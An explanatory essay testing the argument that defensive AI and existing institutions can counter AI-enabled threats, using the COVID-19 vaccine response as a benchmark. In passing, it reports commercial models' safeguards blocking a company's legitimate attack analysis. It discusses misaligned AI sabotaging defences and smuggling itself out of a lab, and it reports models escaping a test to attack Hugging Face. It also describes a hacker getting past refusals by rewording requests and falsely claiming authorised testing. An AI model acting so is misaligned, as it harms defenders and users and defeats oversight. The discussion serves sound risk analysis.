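# Defensive AI and Existing Institutions Against AI-Enabled Threats, with the COVID-19 Vaccine Response as the Reference Case

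## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence can make some harms possible, or cheaper or faster to cause, and it can also help people guard against them. A model that finds flaws in software is useful both to a thief and to the company that wrote the software. "Defensive AI" means AI that people use to detect AI-enabled threats or to design, test and deliver countermeasures. A countermeasure is anything that prevents or limits a harm, such as a vaccine, drug, software patch or air filter. Some people think defensive AI, used by existing expert communities and institutions, will be enough to deal with AI-enabled threats.

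They argue that when a new threat appears, people will notice it, experts with good AI will work out an answer, and regulators, manufacturers, health services and software companies will get that answer to whoever needs it, as these institutions did with COVID-19. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has offered a simpler version that leaves out who has to do what, and by when. He said the risk that AI wipes out humanity is "actually pretty high", but the higher it gets, the more likely humanity is to rally. The online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports his view, with some scorn, in *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*

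The argument concerns what society does once an AI capability exists and has spread, not whether companies should build it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) contrasts "capability-modifying" measures, which change what AI systems exist or who can get them, with "adaptation", which takes both as given and reduces the resulting harm. In one example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing phishing emails. A company can adapt by hiding its staff's contact details, training them to spot the emails, or planting false documents on its servers so that a successful theft is worth less. The paper recommends adaptation to supplement controls on AI, not replace them.

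The COVID-19 vaccine response is the reference case because regulators authorised the first vaccines within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome, and because the vaccines saved millions of lives, according to Harvard Medical School. Institutions could claim a good share of the credit, and the National Academy of Medicine's *AI-Enabled Protein Design* calls the role of public institutions indispensable. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) already treats the response as a model for software and proposes a cyber-defence version of Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 US programme that funded COVID-19 vaccine development, trials and manufacture in parallel.

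### The six premises

For the argument to work, six things have to be true:

1. People notice the threat early enough.
2. Defenders have AI at least as good as the attackers'.
3. Experts can turn that AI into a countermeasure before the harm grows too large.
4. Institutions can approve the countermeasure, make it and deliver it.
5. People use it.
6. The defenders' AI does what they ask of it.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six premises has a 90% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold. The chance that all six hold is then 0.9⁶, or about 53%. This estimate is too harsh in one respect, since a countermeasure that comes late or reaches half the population still prevents a lot of harm, and a society can try several at once. But it shows why someone can be very optimistic about AI and still doubt the conclusion.

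The hope behind premise 2 is that the AI anyone can get hold of will lag behind the best AI. If it does, Bernardi and colleagues suggest, defenders with the best systems could find and fix software flaws faster than attackers with ordinary systems could exploit them. This lead would not settle premise 3, because there may be no cure to find, however good the defenders' science is. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of a very capable AI that predicts how proteins behave, which still might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody developed with a somewhat weaker model.

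A fix can also exist and do little good. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists what a successful defence depends on, including whether an effective solution exists, how much it costs to spread, and how readily people adopt it. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher showed in 2003 that anyone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key that opens every door. Experts understood the problem completely and had a complete fix, which was to stop using master keys, but master keys are useful and locks are expensive to change.

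### The response chain

Protection from a threat requires a series of steps: detection, design, testing, manufacturing, delivery, and uptake by the people who need protecting.

To make a vaccine against a new virus, somebody first has to spot the outbreak and identify the cause. Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of Ethereum, explains in *My response to AI 2027* that the usual PCR test amplifies genetic sequences its makers already know, so it cannot find a virus nobody has seen before, though more complex methods can. Next, scientists choose an antigen, the piece of the virus that the vaccine will present to the immune system. AI already helps with this step. CEPI, an international body that funds vaccines against epidemics, says in *Getting ahead of pandemic threats with better, faster, AI vaccine design* that antigen designs prepared in advance could let scientists create a vaccine against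 a new strain within days. Its 100 Days Mission aims to develop a pandemic vaccine in 100 days. Most of the difference between "within days" and 100 days comes from the later steps. Trials have to show that the vaccine is safe and that it works, a regulator has to review the results, and factories have to make the doses. Then health services have to get the doses to clinics, and people have to come in for them. If the virus evolves in the meantime, as the COVID-19 virus did, scientists may have to update the vaccine and start again from the design step.

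A software patch goes through the same steps at a different pace. Someone finds a flaw, a programmer writes a fix, and the vendor tests it, because a bad patch can do as much damage as an attack. (In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world.) Manufacture is almost instant and almost free, because it only means copying the software. Delivery can be quick too. Shevlane and Dafoe note that much software updates itself over the internet and that a fix to a website can take effect immediately. The delay often comes at the end, because a hospital or a water company has to check that the patch won't break its own systems and find a time when it can interrupt them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls this delay "patch lag", and in critical infrastructure it sometimes lasts for years or decades. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from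 the Washington think tank CSIS, says the value of AI that finds flaws depends on trusted access for defenders, quick decisions about which flaws to fix first, and an effective process for fixing them.

People are protected only once the last step in the chain is complete, so the total time is what matters. If a vaccine takes 300 days from detection to widespread use, 30 of them for design, and AI makes design ten times faster, that step shrinks to 3 days and the total to 273, a reduction of 9%. Even instant design would leave 270 days. In general, if a step takes up a fraction *p* of the total and AI makes it *s* times faster, the new total is 1 − *p* + *p*/*s* of the old one. Institutions can save more time by running steps in parallel, for instance by building factories during trials. The total then depends on the longest sequence of steps that have to wait for one another.

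Saving 27 days can still matter a great deal. If infections double every nine days, they double three times in 27 days, an eightfold increase. A day saved in design helps exactly as much as a day saved in a factory. But the remaining 273 days allow thirty more doublings, enough to turn a single infection into more than a billion if nothing else slows the spread. The most days could be saved in the long steps, which are mostly not the ones where people picture AI helping.

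### Misuse and misaligned AI

The term "AI-enabled threat" covers both a person using AI to do harm and an AI itself acting against people. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, sorts risks partly by whether the user or the AI has the bad intent. In misuse, a user instructs the system to cause harm that its developer did not want, while in misalignment the system knowingly causes such harm itself. The paper uses "knowingly" very broadly, to include even a bias the system picked up in training. It sets aside plain mistakes, such as an AI that runs a power grid and burns out a line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. Misuse and misalignment can also occur together. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help smuggle a copy of it out of the laboratory.

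To counter misuse, Shah and colleagues want to keep dangerous capabilities away from bad actors and use AI to harden society's defences, for example by patching infrastructure quickly. This use of AI is more or less what supporters of defensive AI argue for. To counter misalignment, Shah and colleagues want to train the system better and, in case that fails, to limit its access and monitor it constantly, as a company would with an employee it does not trust.

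Premise 6, that the defenders' AI does what they ask, matters far more in the second situation. When the attacker is human, the defenders' AI may make errors, but they are unrelated to the attacker's plans. A model that gets one antigen design in ten wrong is a nuisance, and laboratory tests will catch most of the bad designs. A misaligned AI doing the same work could make its errors where they would do the most damage, and it might also be the system that checks the tests.

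*AI 2027*, a scenario co-written by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, describes misaligned AI systems that gain the trust of companies and governments and then kill most of humanity. Buterin replied that defences would improve too. He argued that if the world's strongest AI can cover the land in factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit our buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters. He also expected future ways of boosting immunity to be far better than the COVID-19 vaccines. In the comments on Kokotajlo's post *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), the researcher Abram Demski objected that in this scenario the defences would come from AI, and all the best AIs would be on the same side. They could fail to produce the defences that would stop them, or produce poor ones. He thought more AI companies might not help much, since they would all train their systems with similar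 methods and data.

Tom Davidson, another commenter, was more hopeful. He suggested that the company's staff could ask the AI for its fifty most promising defensive projects, ask human experts separately for theirs, and get suspicious if the AI had missed a good one. Kokotajlo doubted that this would settle anything, because people would disagree about whether the AI was sabotaging the work or merely had different priorities. Davidson's check seems worthwhile, but it can only detect missing ideas that humans can come up with themselves.

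### Offence-defence balance, resilience and open-weight models

The phrase "offence-defence balance" comes from international relations, where it refers to how easy it is to attack compared with defending. In debates about AI, the question is usually whether a given capability or sum of money helps attackers or defenders more. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan see advantages on both sides. Defenders can look for flaws with deeper access to their own systems than outsiders have, while attackers don't have to wait for an organisation to adopt a new tool. *Superintelligence Strategy* adds that an attacker needs only one overlooked flaw while the defender has to deal with all of them, and that a pathogen keeps copying itself while defenders work. The balance therefore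 depends on the defender's circumstances as well as the technology. The same flaw-finding program favours the defender if a website's owner can fix a flaw in an afternoon, but favours the attacker if a hospital needs a year to fix it.

Resilience is the capacity of a society or system to withstand harm, adapt and recover. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the measures that build it into those that resist a shock, absorb it, help people recover from it, and leave them less vulnerable to the next one. For a cyberattack, these might be, in order, a second check at login, a network split into sections so that an infection can't spread between them, backups kept offline, and a duty to report incidents so that others can learn from them. None of these measures requires AI. Resilience matters to the argument because it gives defenders more time. For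 example, a hospital with good backups can survive an attack even if the software patch arrives a week late.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers a model learns in training and uses to turn inputs into outputs. (Many people call such models "open source", but that term implies publishing the training code and data as well.) Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, which helps researchers and defenders without much money. But as Bengio and colleagues explain, nobody can recall the copies, users can strip out the safeguards, and the developer cannot make anyone install a fix. Open-weight models therefore limit how long the lead that premise 2 relies on can last. Kapoor and Narayanan think the most capable models are at most a few months ahead of what is publicly available, while Bengio and colleagues put the lead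 over open-weight models at less than a year.

### Three views of the argument

Kapoor and Narayanan are the best-known defenders of the view that ordinary institutions are enough. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a tool that people can and should remain in control of, and they argue that this does not require drastic policy. They think resilience depends on money and competent government, and they acknowledge that the US government is not good at routine policymaking.

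A second view is that the same defences can work, but only if people build them ahead of the threat. Buterin's programme of "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, is one example. Another is Ee and Kraprayoon's warning that defenders can easily waste the "adaptation buffer", the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability.

The third view is that defences will fall behind. *Superintelligence Strategy* reaches this conclusion for biology and critical infrastructure, where it argues that attackers have the advantage. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also criticises the institutions themselves. It reports frequent encounters with policymakers in Washington who believe that the AI companies have their systems under control, and with people in the AI industry who believe that regulation will fix the problem.

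## How the COVID-19 vaccines were made and delivered

Chinese authorities shared the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine for emergency use on 11 December, 335 days later, and Moderna's on 18 December, after 342 days. Moderna's vaccine, mRNA-1273, is easier to follow along the response chain. Moderna (2020) published the dates of the early steps when the first volunteer received a dose, and the company's president, Stephen Hoge, gave Congress most of the later dates in *Hearing Before the House Energy and Commerce Committee* (2021). NIAID, the infectious-disease institute of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), developed the vaccine with Moderna, and its *Phase 3 Clinical Trial of Investigational Vaccine for COVID-19 Begins* (2020) gives the start date of the large trial.

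| Date in 2020 | Step | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Chinese authorities share the genome | – |
| 13 January | NIH and Moderna fix the vaccine's design | 2 |
| 7 February | Moderna completes the first batch for human use | 25 |
| 24 February | Moderna finishes testing the batch and ships it | 17 |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives a dose (phase 1) | 21 |
| 27 July | Phase 3 begins | 133 |
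| 30 November | Moderna reports the main result and applies to the FDA | 126 |
| 18 December | The FDA authorises the vaccine | 18 |

Design took two days out of 342, so instant design would have brought the vaccine forward to 16 December. The human trials, from the first volunteer to the main result, took 259 days, or 76% of the total.

The virus had been spreading since December 2019, before the table starts and before anyone could read its genome. In the 42 days between the choice of design and Moderna's shipment of the first batch, confirmed cases worldwide rose from a few dozen to over 80,000, according to Endpoints News' *NIH-partnered Moderna ships off its PhI-ready coronavirus vaccine candidate*. That is about eleven doublings, though part of the rise came from doctors testing more people.

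The dates of the first COVID-19 vaccines suggest that mRNA, the technology behind both of the vaccines that the FDA authorised in 2020, mattered less to the speed than people often think. *Navigating the World that COVID-19 Made*, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, includes a timeline in which Moderna began its first human trial five or six weeks before three other companies. Pfizer and AstraZeneca started theirs on 23 April, and the Chinese company Sinopharm started on 29 April with a much older kind of vaccine, made by growing the virus and killing it. But Sinopharm began phase 3 on 18 July, nine days before Moderna. All four vaccines got their first authorisation from a regulator that the Center counts as stringent between day 326 and day 384. They used three different technologies and finished within two months of each other, which suggests that the pace depended mostly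 on something they had in common. The obvious candidate is the need to test a vaccine on tens of thousands of people.

### What existed before January 2020

The design took two days because scientists had already done most of the work for other viruses. A coronavirus uses its spike protein to enter a cell, and the protein changes shape as the virus fuses with the cell. The most useful antibodies recognise the spike's shape before fusion, so a vaccine should present that shape to the immune system. But the protein is unstable in that shape and tends to spring into the later one.

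*SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness* (Corbett, Edwards and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers solved this problem. They replaced two of the protein's building blocks with proline, which held the spike in its earlier shape. The change worked on the virus that causes MERS, a respiratory disease, and then on the original SARS virus and a third coronavirus. *Immunogenicity and structures of a rationally designed prefusion MERS-CoV spike antigen* (2017) reported that cells produced far more of the stabilised MERS protein and that it drew a strong antibody response. When the new genome appeared, the NIH team made the same two replacements on a computer within 24 hours, without first testing them in an experiment.

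The NIH researchers had chosen MERS as a "prototype pathogen", a virus they could study closely enough that the answers would carry over to others in its family. Before the pandemic they had already put the stabilised MERS spike into an mRNA vaccine and protected mice from a lethal dose of the virus. They also gave some mice too little vaccine to protect them fully, to check that it wouldn't make the disease worse, as a few earlier vaccines against other viruses had done in people who were later infected. Those mice lost some weight and recovered. MERS still has no vaccine, as *A stabilized MERS-CoV spike ferritin nanoparticle vaccine* (2026) notes, although it kills over 30% of the people known to have caught it.

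The delivery technology was older still. Messenger RNA (mRNA) is a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. An mRNA vaccine gets the body's cells to make the spike, and the immune system learns to attack it. The mRNA needs protection on its way to the cells, so manufacturers wrap it in a lipid nanoparticle, a tiny bubble of fat. NIAID's *COVID-19 mRNA Vaccines* (2022) traces the idea to an experiment in 1995. Researchers then spent years making mRNA more stable and less likely to provoke the wrong immune reaction. An mRNA vaccine first gave protection in 2012, researchers had good lipid nanoparticles by 2015, and the first human tests followed in 2017.

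Moderna had spent ten years developing mRNA technology and raised over $5 billion. It had worked on coronavirus vaccines since 2015, begun building a factory in 2016, and made more than 100 batches of mRNA for human trials in the two years before the pandemic. The factory probably saved more time than any other preparation. Corbett and colleagues say that making a protein vaccine to the standard needed for human trials typically takes more than a year, while manufacturers can make an mRNA vaccine in weeks.

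According to Boston Magazine's *The Untold Story of Moderna's Race for a COVID-19 Vaccine*, Moderna and the NIH agreed to treat the Wuhan virus as a dry run and start as soon as its sequence was online, to find out how fast they could go. The 342 days followed about 25 years of research, with a factory already built and a team waiting for the genome. Still, Moderna warned its investors in March 2020 that no regulator had ever approved an mRNA product for sale.

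### Paying for doses before the result

A vaccine normally takes a decade or more to develop, and much of that time is spent waiting. A company tests the vaccine on a few dozen people to check its safety and find a dose (phase 1), then on a few hundred (phase 2), then on thousands to learn whether it prevents the disease (phase 3). After each phase, the company studies the results and decides whether the next phase is worth the money. It has little reason to prepare a factory for mass production before it knows it will have a vaccine to sell.

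Moderna overlapped nearly all of these steps. It started making the first human-grade batch while the NIH was still testing the vaccine in mice. Phase 2 began on 29 May, eleven days after the company reported antibodies in the first eight phase 1 volunteers, and phase 3 began nineteen days after phase 2 had enrolled its last volunteer. Moderna ran all three phases, but took the risk of starting each new phase before the previous one had finished.

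That risk was mostly financial, and the US government took on a large part of it through Operation Warp Speed and the agencies behind it. CEPI had paid for the first batch. In April 2020 the government's biomedical development agency, BARDA, committed up to $483 million for Moderna's trials and for expanding production, and in July it added up to $471.6 million for the later trials. Moderna signed up the manufacturer Lonza in May and the bottling company Catalent in June, with the government's help. In August Moderna agreed to supply the government with doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine would work. If phase 3 had failed, the public would have lost close to a billion dollars and been left with a stock of useless vaccine.

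About seven months passed between the Lonza agreement and the first deliveries. If Moderna had waited for authorisation before looking for a manufacturer, and everything else had taken as long, large deliveries would have begun around July 2021. Pfizer took no Warp Speed money for development, but it did have a $1.95 billion American order for its first 100 million doses, payable if the vaccine succeeded. Other governments made similar promises. *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* (Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developing and delivering the vaccines cost $79.4 billion worldwide.

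Money did not remove every obstacle. By early 2021, filling and finishing vials was slowing Moderna's production, and one of its remedies was to put more doses in each vial. Delays at clinics also slowed vaccination. By the end of December 2020, Moderna had delivered 17.8 million doses to the federal government, and Pfizer had delivered millions more. Officials had aimed to vaccinate 20 million Americans by then, but about three million had received a first dose.

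### The phase 3 trial

Moderna and NIAID enrolled 30,000 volunteers and gave half the vaccine and half a placebo, an injection with no vaccine in it. Then they waited for some of them to catch COVID-19 in their daily lives.

A trial like this ends when enough people have fallen ill. Suppose the researchers need 150 cases among 15,000 people on placebo. That takes ten weeks if one person in a thousand falls ill each week, but almost two years if one in ten thousand does. The American epidemic in the autumn of 2020 was a disaster, but it sped up the trial a great deal. At Moderna's first look at the data, in mid-November, 95 volunteers had developed COVID-19, and two weeks later 196 had. A country that had suppressed the virus, such as New Zealand, could not have run this trial on its own population in any reasonable time.

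Of those 196 people, 11 had received the vaccine and 185 the placebo. Everyone who became severely ill had received the placebo. About the same number of people in the trial were given the vaccine as the placebo, so the efficacy of Moderna's vaccine, the share of cases it prevented, was roughly 1 − 11/185, or 94%. The published figure is 94.1%, and *mRNA vaccines against viral pathogens* gives 95% for Pfizer's vaccine.

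Some parts of the trial would have taken just as long even with more infections. Volunteers received two doses 28 days apart, and the researchers counted only illnesses that began at least 14 days after the second. No illness could count until 42 days after a volunteer joined, a third of the 126 days the trial took to produce its result. The FDA also wanted a median of two months of safety data after the last dose. Under the 100 Days Mission, the deadline would have fallen in late April 2020, when Moderna was still running its phase 1 trial of 45 people.

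### How many lives the vaccines saved

Nobody can observe how many people would have died without the vaccines, and the two best-known estimates of the deaths they prevented differ by a factor of about eight. The larger comes from *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022), which covers 185 countries and territories, excluding China, from 8 December 2020, the day of the first vaccination outside a trial, to 8 December 2021. Watson and colleagues fitted a model of the virus's spread to each country's deaths to estimate how readily the virus would have passed between people at each point in the pandemic if nobody had been immune. They then ran the model again with the same transmissibility but no vaccines, and counted the additional deaths.

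Using officially reported COVID-19 deaths, they estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in the year. Because many countries record deaths badly, they repeated the exercise with excess deaths, meaning all deaths above the number expected in a normal year, and used *The Economist*'s estimates where no such data existed. This raised the total to 19.8 million. The choice of measure matters most in the poorest countries, where the estimate of lives saved rises from about 20,000 to 180,000.

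The epidemiologist John Ioannidis and colleagues at Stanford estimated in 2025 that vaccines had prevented 2.5 million deaths worldwide up to October 2024, a much longer period than Watson's, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million. That is one death prevented for every 5,400 doses, as The Washington Times (2025) reported, and 90% of the people saved were 60 or older. Broadly, the team multiplied the number of people in each age group who would have caught the virus by the share of infections that kill at that age and the share of those deaths that a vaccine prevents. They did not model the course of the epidemic. More than half of the lives they count come from the Omicron period, after Watson's year had ended, so the two estimates differ even more for the months they both cover.

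Estimates can easily differ this much because each is the product of several numbers. Halving the number of infections, the fatality rate and the vaccine's protection cuts the result to an eighth, though none of these changes would look outrageous on its own. Ioannidis has long argued for lower fatality rates than most other researchers use, and Watson and colleagues confirm that their total depends on the rate they assume. It also depends on how easily the Delta variant could infect people already immune.

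Watson's figure of 19.8 million includes people whom vaccines saved indirectly, by keeping others from infecting them. This can't explain the gap, because direct protection alone accounts for 15.5 million.

The assumption that people would have behaved in the same way without vaccines probably matters more. In 2021 Britain and other rich countries lifted restrictions because most of their adults had been vaccinated. In Watson's scenario without vaccines, they lift them anyway. The paper's totals imply about 6.4 million excess deaths before vaccination began, and the model estimates 31.4 million deaths in the following year without vaccines, almost five times as many. Delta was more dangerous and would have killed many people, but it is hard to believe that governments and frightened families would not have changed their behaviour in response. Watson and colleagues say they did not try to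 predict how people would have responded, so their 95% interval of 19.1 to 20.4 million does not account for this uncertainty, which is by far the largest.

Ioannidis told the medical publication IDSE that the early estimates rested on "2021 speculations", according to *New study shows millions saved by COVID vaccination* on EATG's site. He has a point, but his own total looks low. A different study, described in CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months*, compared deaths from all causes as 141 countries vaccinated their people. It found nearly as many lives saved by August 2021 as Ioannidis found in almost four years. The true number is probably between the two best-known estimates, but it is hard to be more precise. Neither total includes the harm from the longer lockdowns that would have happened without vaccines.

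The programme cost $79.4 billion, or about $4,000 per life saved on Watson's higher estimate of lives saved and about $32,000 on Ioannidis's. The second figure should be somewhat higher, since it leaves out what countries spent on doses after 2021. Rich countries routinely spend far more than either amount to save a life, so the dispute doesn't much affect how the response should be judged.

### Supply, refusal and new variants

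The first year's doses went mostly to the countries that could pay for them. *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* (Gozzi, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2023) found that by 1 October 2021 richer countries had given more than 100 doses per 100 people on average, while low-income countries had given 3.6.

Governments had anticipated this problem and set up COVAX, a scheme to buy and share vaccines jointly. It aimed to cover 20% of the population in poorer countries by the end of 2021. Watson and colleagues counted 41 countries still short of that target in early December. Rich countries had bought much of the supply, manufacturers had not delivered all the doses they had promised COVAX, and some doses arrived close to their expiry date. The scheme also relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, which stopped deliveries in May 2021 during India's Delta wave.

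Gozzi and colleagues estimated that if twenty lower-income countries had vaccinated people at the American rate, they would have avoided between 54% and 94% of their COVID-19 deaths in the year to October 2021, depending on the country. They also estimated that if each country had received only the doses it actually got, but had started on the same day as the United States, deaths would have fallen by between 6% and 50%. Zambia, which started in April, would have gained four months, but it had so few doses that the extra time would have prevented only about 4,000 deaths.

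Watson and colleagues estimate that missing the COVAX target led to far fewer deaths, about 157,000. The two results are compatible because the target was only 20% coverage, well below the American rate used in the other estimate. Both estimates concern deaths that existing, effective vaccines could have prevented. People died because production was limited and other countries received doses before theirs did.

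Some people did not want the vaccine even where there were plenty of doses. By 2023, two years after it had become free and easy for American adults to get, about one American in five had still not had a single dose. Watson and colleagues list hesitancy among the reasons for poor coverage in many other countries.

The virus also changed. The vaccines still protected people well against severe illness, but they became much worse at preventing infection once Omicron spread. The World Health Organization (WHO) named Omicron on 26 November 2021, and the FDA authorised boosters redesigned for it 278 days later, on 31 August 2022, although the redesign was a small alteration to a vaccine that factories were already making. Part of the delay came in June, when the FDA asked manufacturers to target newer versions of Omicron because the original had largely disappeared.

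### A faulty test and a cheap steroid

While Moderna was finishing its first batch in February 2020, the United States was failing at the much easier task of testing for the virus. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had designed its own test and sent kits to public health laboratories across the country, but many found that the kits gave unreliable results, even on samples with no virus. Other laboratories could have made their own tests, but the emergency rules required them to get the FDA's permission to use them, and the FDA did not relax those rules until 29 February. As a result, health officials had very little information about where the virus was for most of a month.

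German researchers had published a working test in January, and many American university laboratories knew how to make one. Tests were still scarce in the United States because the government relied on a single supplier, the supplier made a mistake, and a rule meant to guarantee quality kept the alternatives out.

In the British RECOVERY trial, institutions did much better with far less money. Researchers at Oxford enrolled their first patient in March 2020 and tested several existing drugs at once on patients in ordinary National Health Service hospitals. They kept the paperwork short enough for busy doctors to take part. On 16 June they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid in use for decades, cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators and by about a fifth among those receiving oxygen. It did not help patients who needed no oxygen.

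The trial took about three months from first patient to result. Hospitals could use the finding almost immediately because they already stocked dexamethasone and doctors knew its side effects. When an existing drug works, nobody has to design a new one, set up most of the manufacturing, or run a new safety programme from the beginning. The trial still had to be large because doctors had disagreed about steroids for COVID-19, and a few hundred patients would not have settled the question.

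### The evidence on premises 1 to 5

The first premise is that people notice the threat early enough. Vaccine development could start in January only because scientists identified the virus within weeks. But even with the virus identified, the United States could not find its own cases in February, when finding them would have helped most.

COVID-19 offers almost no evidence on the second premise, that defenders will have AI at least as good as the attackers'. Nobody was redesigning the virus to get past the vaccine, and the important decision about the spike protein came from years of laboratory work on MERS, not from AI.

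The third premise, that experts can produce a countermeasure before the harm grows too large, has the strongest support, though the experts had a very long head start. What counts as "too large" is a matter of judgement. The vaccines saved millions of people, but on Watson's figures roughly 6.4 million had already died by the time they arrived.

The evidence on the fourth premise differs by place. Regulators reviewed the applications in about three weeks, and governments paid for factories at the right time. But the same governments then kept most of the early doses for their own citizens, so the institutions' record looks far better in Massachusetts than in Zambia.

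Most people who were offered the vaccine took it. A faster vaccine might not have persuaded the rest, since many of them said they distrusted this one because it had come so quickly.

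## The view that ordinary institutions and resilience are enough

Kapoor and Narayanan take most of their evidence from computer security rather than from vaccines. They set out their general view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, and applied it to the misuse of AI in a second Knight Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, in May 2026. A "normal" technology in their sense can be dangerous and can change society enormously. They count electricity as one because the changes it brought took decades and left people in control. Drawing on their account, the journalist Derek Thompson writes in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that new technologies normally go through a period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up, as American coal mining did.

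A government worried about dangerous AI can try to limit who gets it, for instance by licensing developers or banning open-weight models. Kapoor and Narayanan call this nonproliferation, after the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and would rather governments focus on resilience.

### Limits on who can use a model

Nuclear nonproliferation has needed a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It was at least partly enforceable because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is very hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent to enriched uranium for AI, since the main techniques are public and rival states can match the best models within months. Relying on limited access therefore creates a single point of failure, because the protection is lost once somebody outside the limits releases a comparable model.

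Events soon after the essay support them on timing. In June 2026 the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 appeared, and the UK's AI Security Institute judged it only four to seven months behind the best models, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* (2026). The same month, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models because of a reported way around their safeguards, then lifted the restrictions 18 days later.

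Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests. Kapoor and Narayanan think this can stop casual attackers but not determined ones, because a model rarely has enough information about the person using it. Someone who asks for a persuasive email to a company's accountant may be selling software or trying to steal a password, and the email may be the same in both cases.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two leading American models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He told the models he was carrying out an authorised security test. In over 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of the rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with an open-weight model on his own computer.

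Safeguards on AI models can also hinder defenders. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, was investigating a break-in that turned out to be the work of OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. Aspen Digital reports that when Hugging Face asked commercial models to help analyse the attack, their safeguards blocked the requests, so the company used the open model GLM-5.2 instead. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open models narrow the gap between attackers and defenders. The company's business depends on open models, but this incident supports its argument.

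Still, a few months may matter more than Kapoor and Narayanan suggest. Four to seven months is between a third and two thirds of the time Moderna's vaccine took from genome to authorisation. They accept that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare. But they think that if limits can gain a few months at most, building the defences is the urgent job.

### Defences further down the line

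If an AI model can't tell whether a user is a salesman or a thief, other defences have to stop the fraud. Email providers filter out suspicious messages, browsers block dangerous websites, and employers train their staff. These defences developed over decades against human criminals. Kapoor and Narayanan want companies to strengthen them against AI, since a filter can catch a fraudulent email whether a person or an AI wrote it.

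Kapoor and Narayanan make the same argument about biology. An attacker who gets information from an AI still needs materials, specialised equipment, and practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Governments can act at each of these points without controlling AI development, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA more effectively and tracking who has access to dangerous materials. Kapoor and Narayanan also suggest asking trusted experts to look for gaps in these controls. In 2025 they went further, writing that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk because information about bioweapons is already online. That seems too quick, because an AI can answer questions and correct a user's mistakes. This makes it more like a teacher than a library, and a teacher can pass on some of the practical skill that they assume attackers lack.

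Several modest defences might beat one good one. Suppose an attacker has to get past four independent checks, each of which stops half of all attempts. Only 0.5⁴, or about 6%, of attempts will succeed. If one check fails completely, 12.5% will succeed. A restriction on models that stops 90% of attempts lets 10% through, but it lets all of them through once an equivalent model is freely available.

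A 6% success rate offers more protection against biological attacks than against cyberattacks. At that rate, an attacker needs about sixteen attempts on average to succeed once. A criminal with an AI can make sixteen attempts on a company's network in a morning, while someone trying to make a biological weapon would spend money and risk arrest each time. But a single success in biology could do far more harm. The calculation also assumes that the checks are independent, and they often aren't, because a skilled attacker who can get past one is more likely to get past the next.

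Most of the policies that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend would be useful however AI develops. They include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. They also favour open model releases, so that defenders everywhere have good AI and no single company's model becomes a weak point for everyone. They acknowledge that open releases could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if one ever exists, so they recommend this policy cautiously.

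### Worms and bug-finding tools

A worm is a program that copies itself between computers on a network. Worms were a new kind of threat that came with the internet, and they did billions of dollars of damage. Software companies responded by making browsers and operating systems safer, testing their code automatically, and getting better at patching. They also began to offer "bug bounties", payments to people who report a flaw to the developer instead of exploiting it. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that society did not respond to worms by restricting access to computers.

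Their other example is closer to present-day AI. A "fuzzer" is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of odd inputs to see which make it crash, since a crash often points to a flaw. A "symbolic execution engine" treats a program's inputs as unknowns, as in algebra, and works out which values would lead the program down each possible path. For years, both have been far better than unaided humans at finding certain flaws, and anyone could download them for free. Both could have greatly helped criminals, but they became standard tools for defenders, who funded much of their development and could use them with fuller access to their own systems. Google has since added language models to its fuzzing tools. Kapoor and Narayanan ask why language models should need extraordinary measures if society has already adapted to superhuman bug-finding without any.

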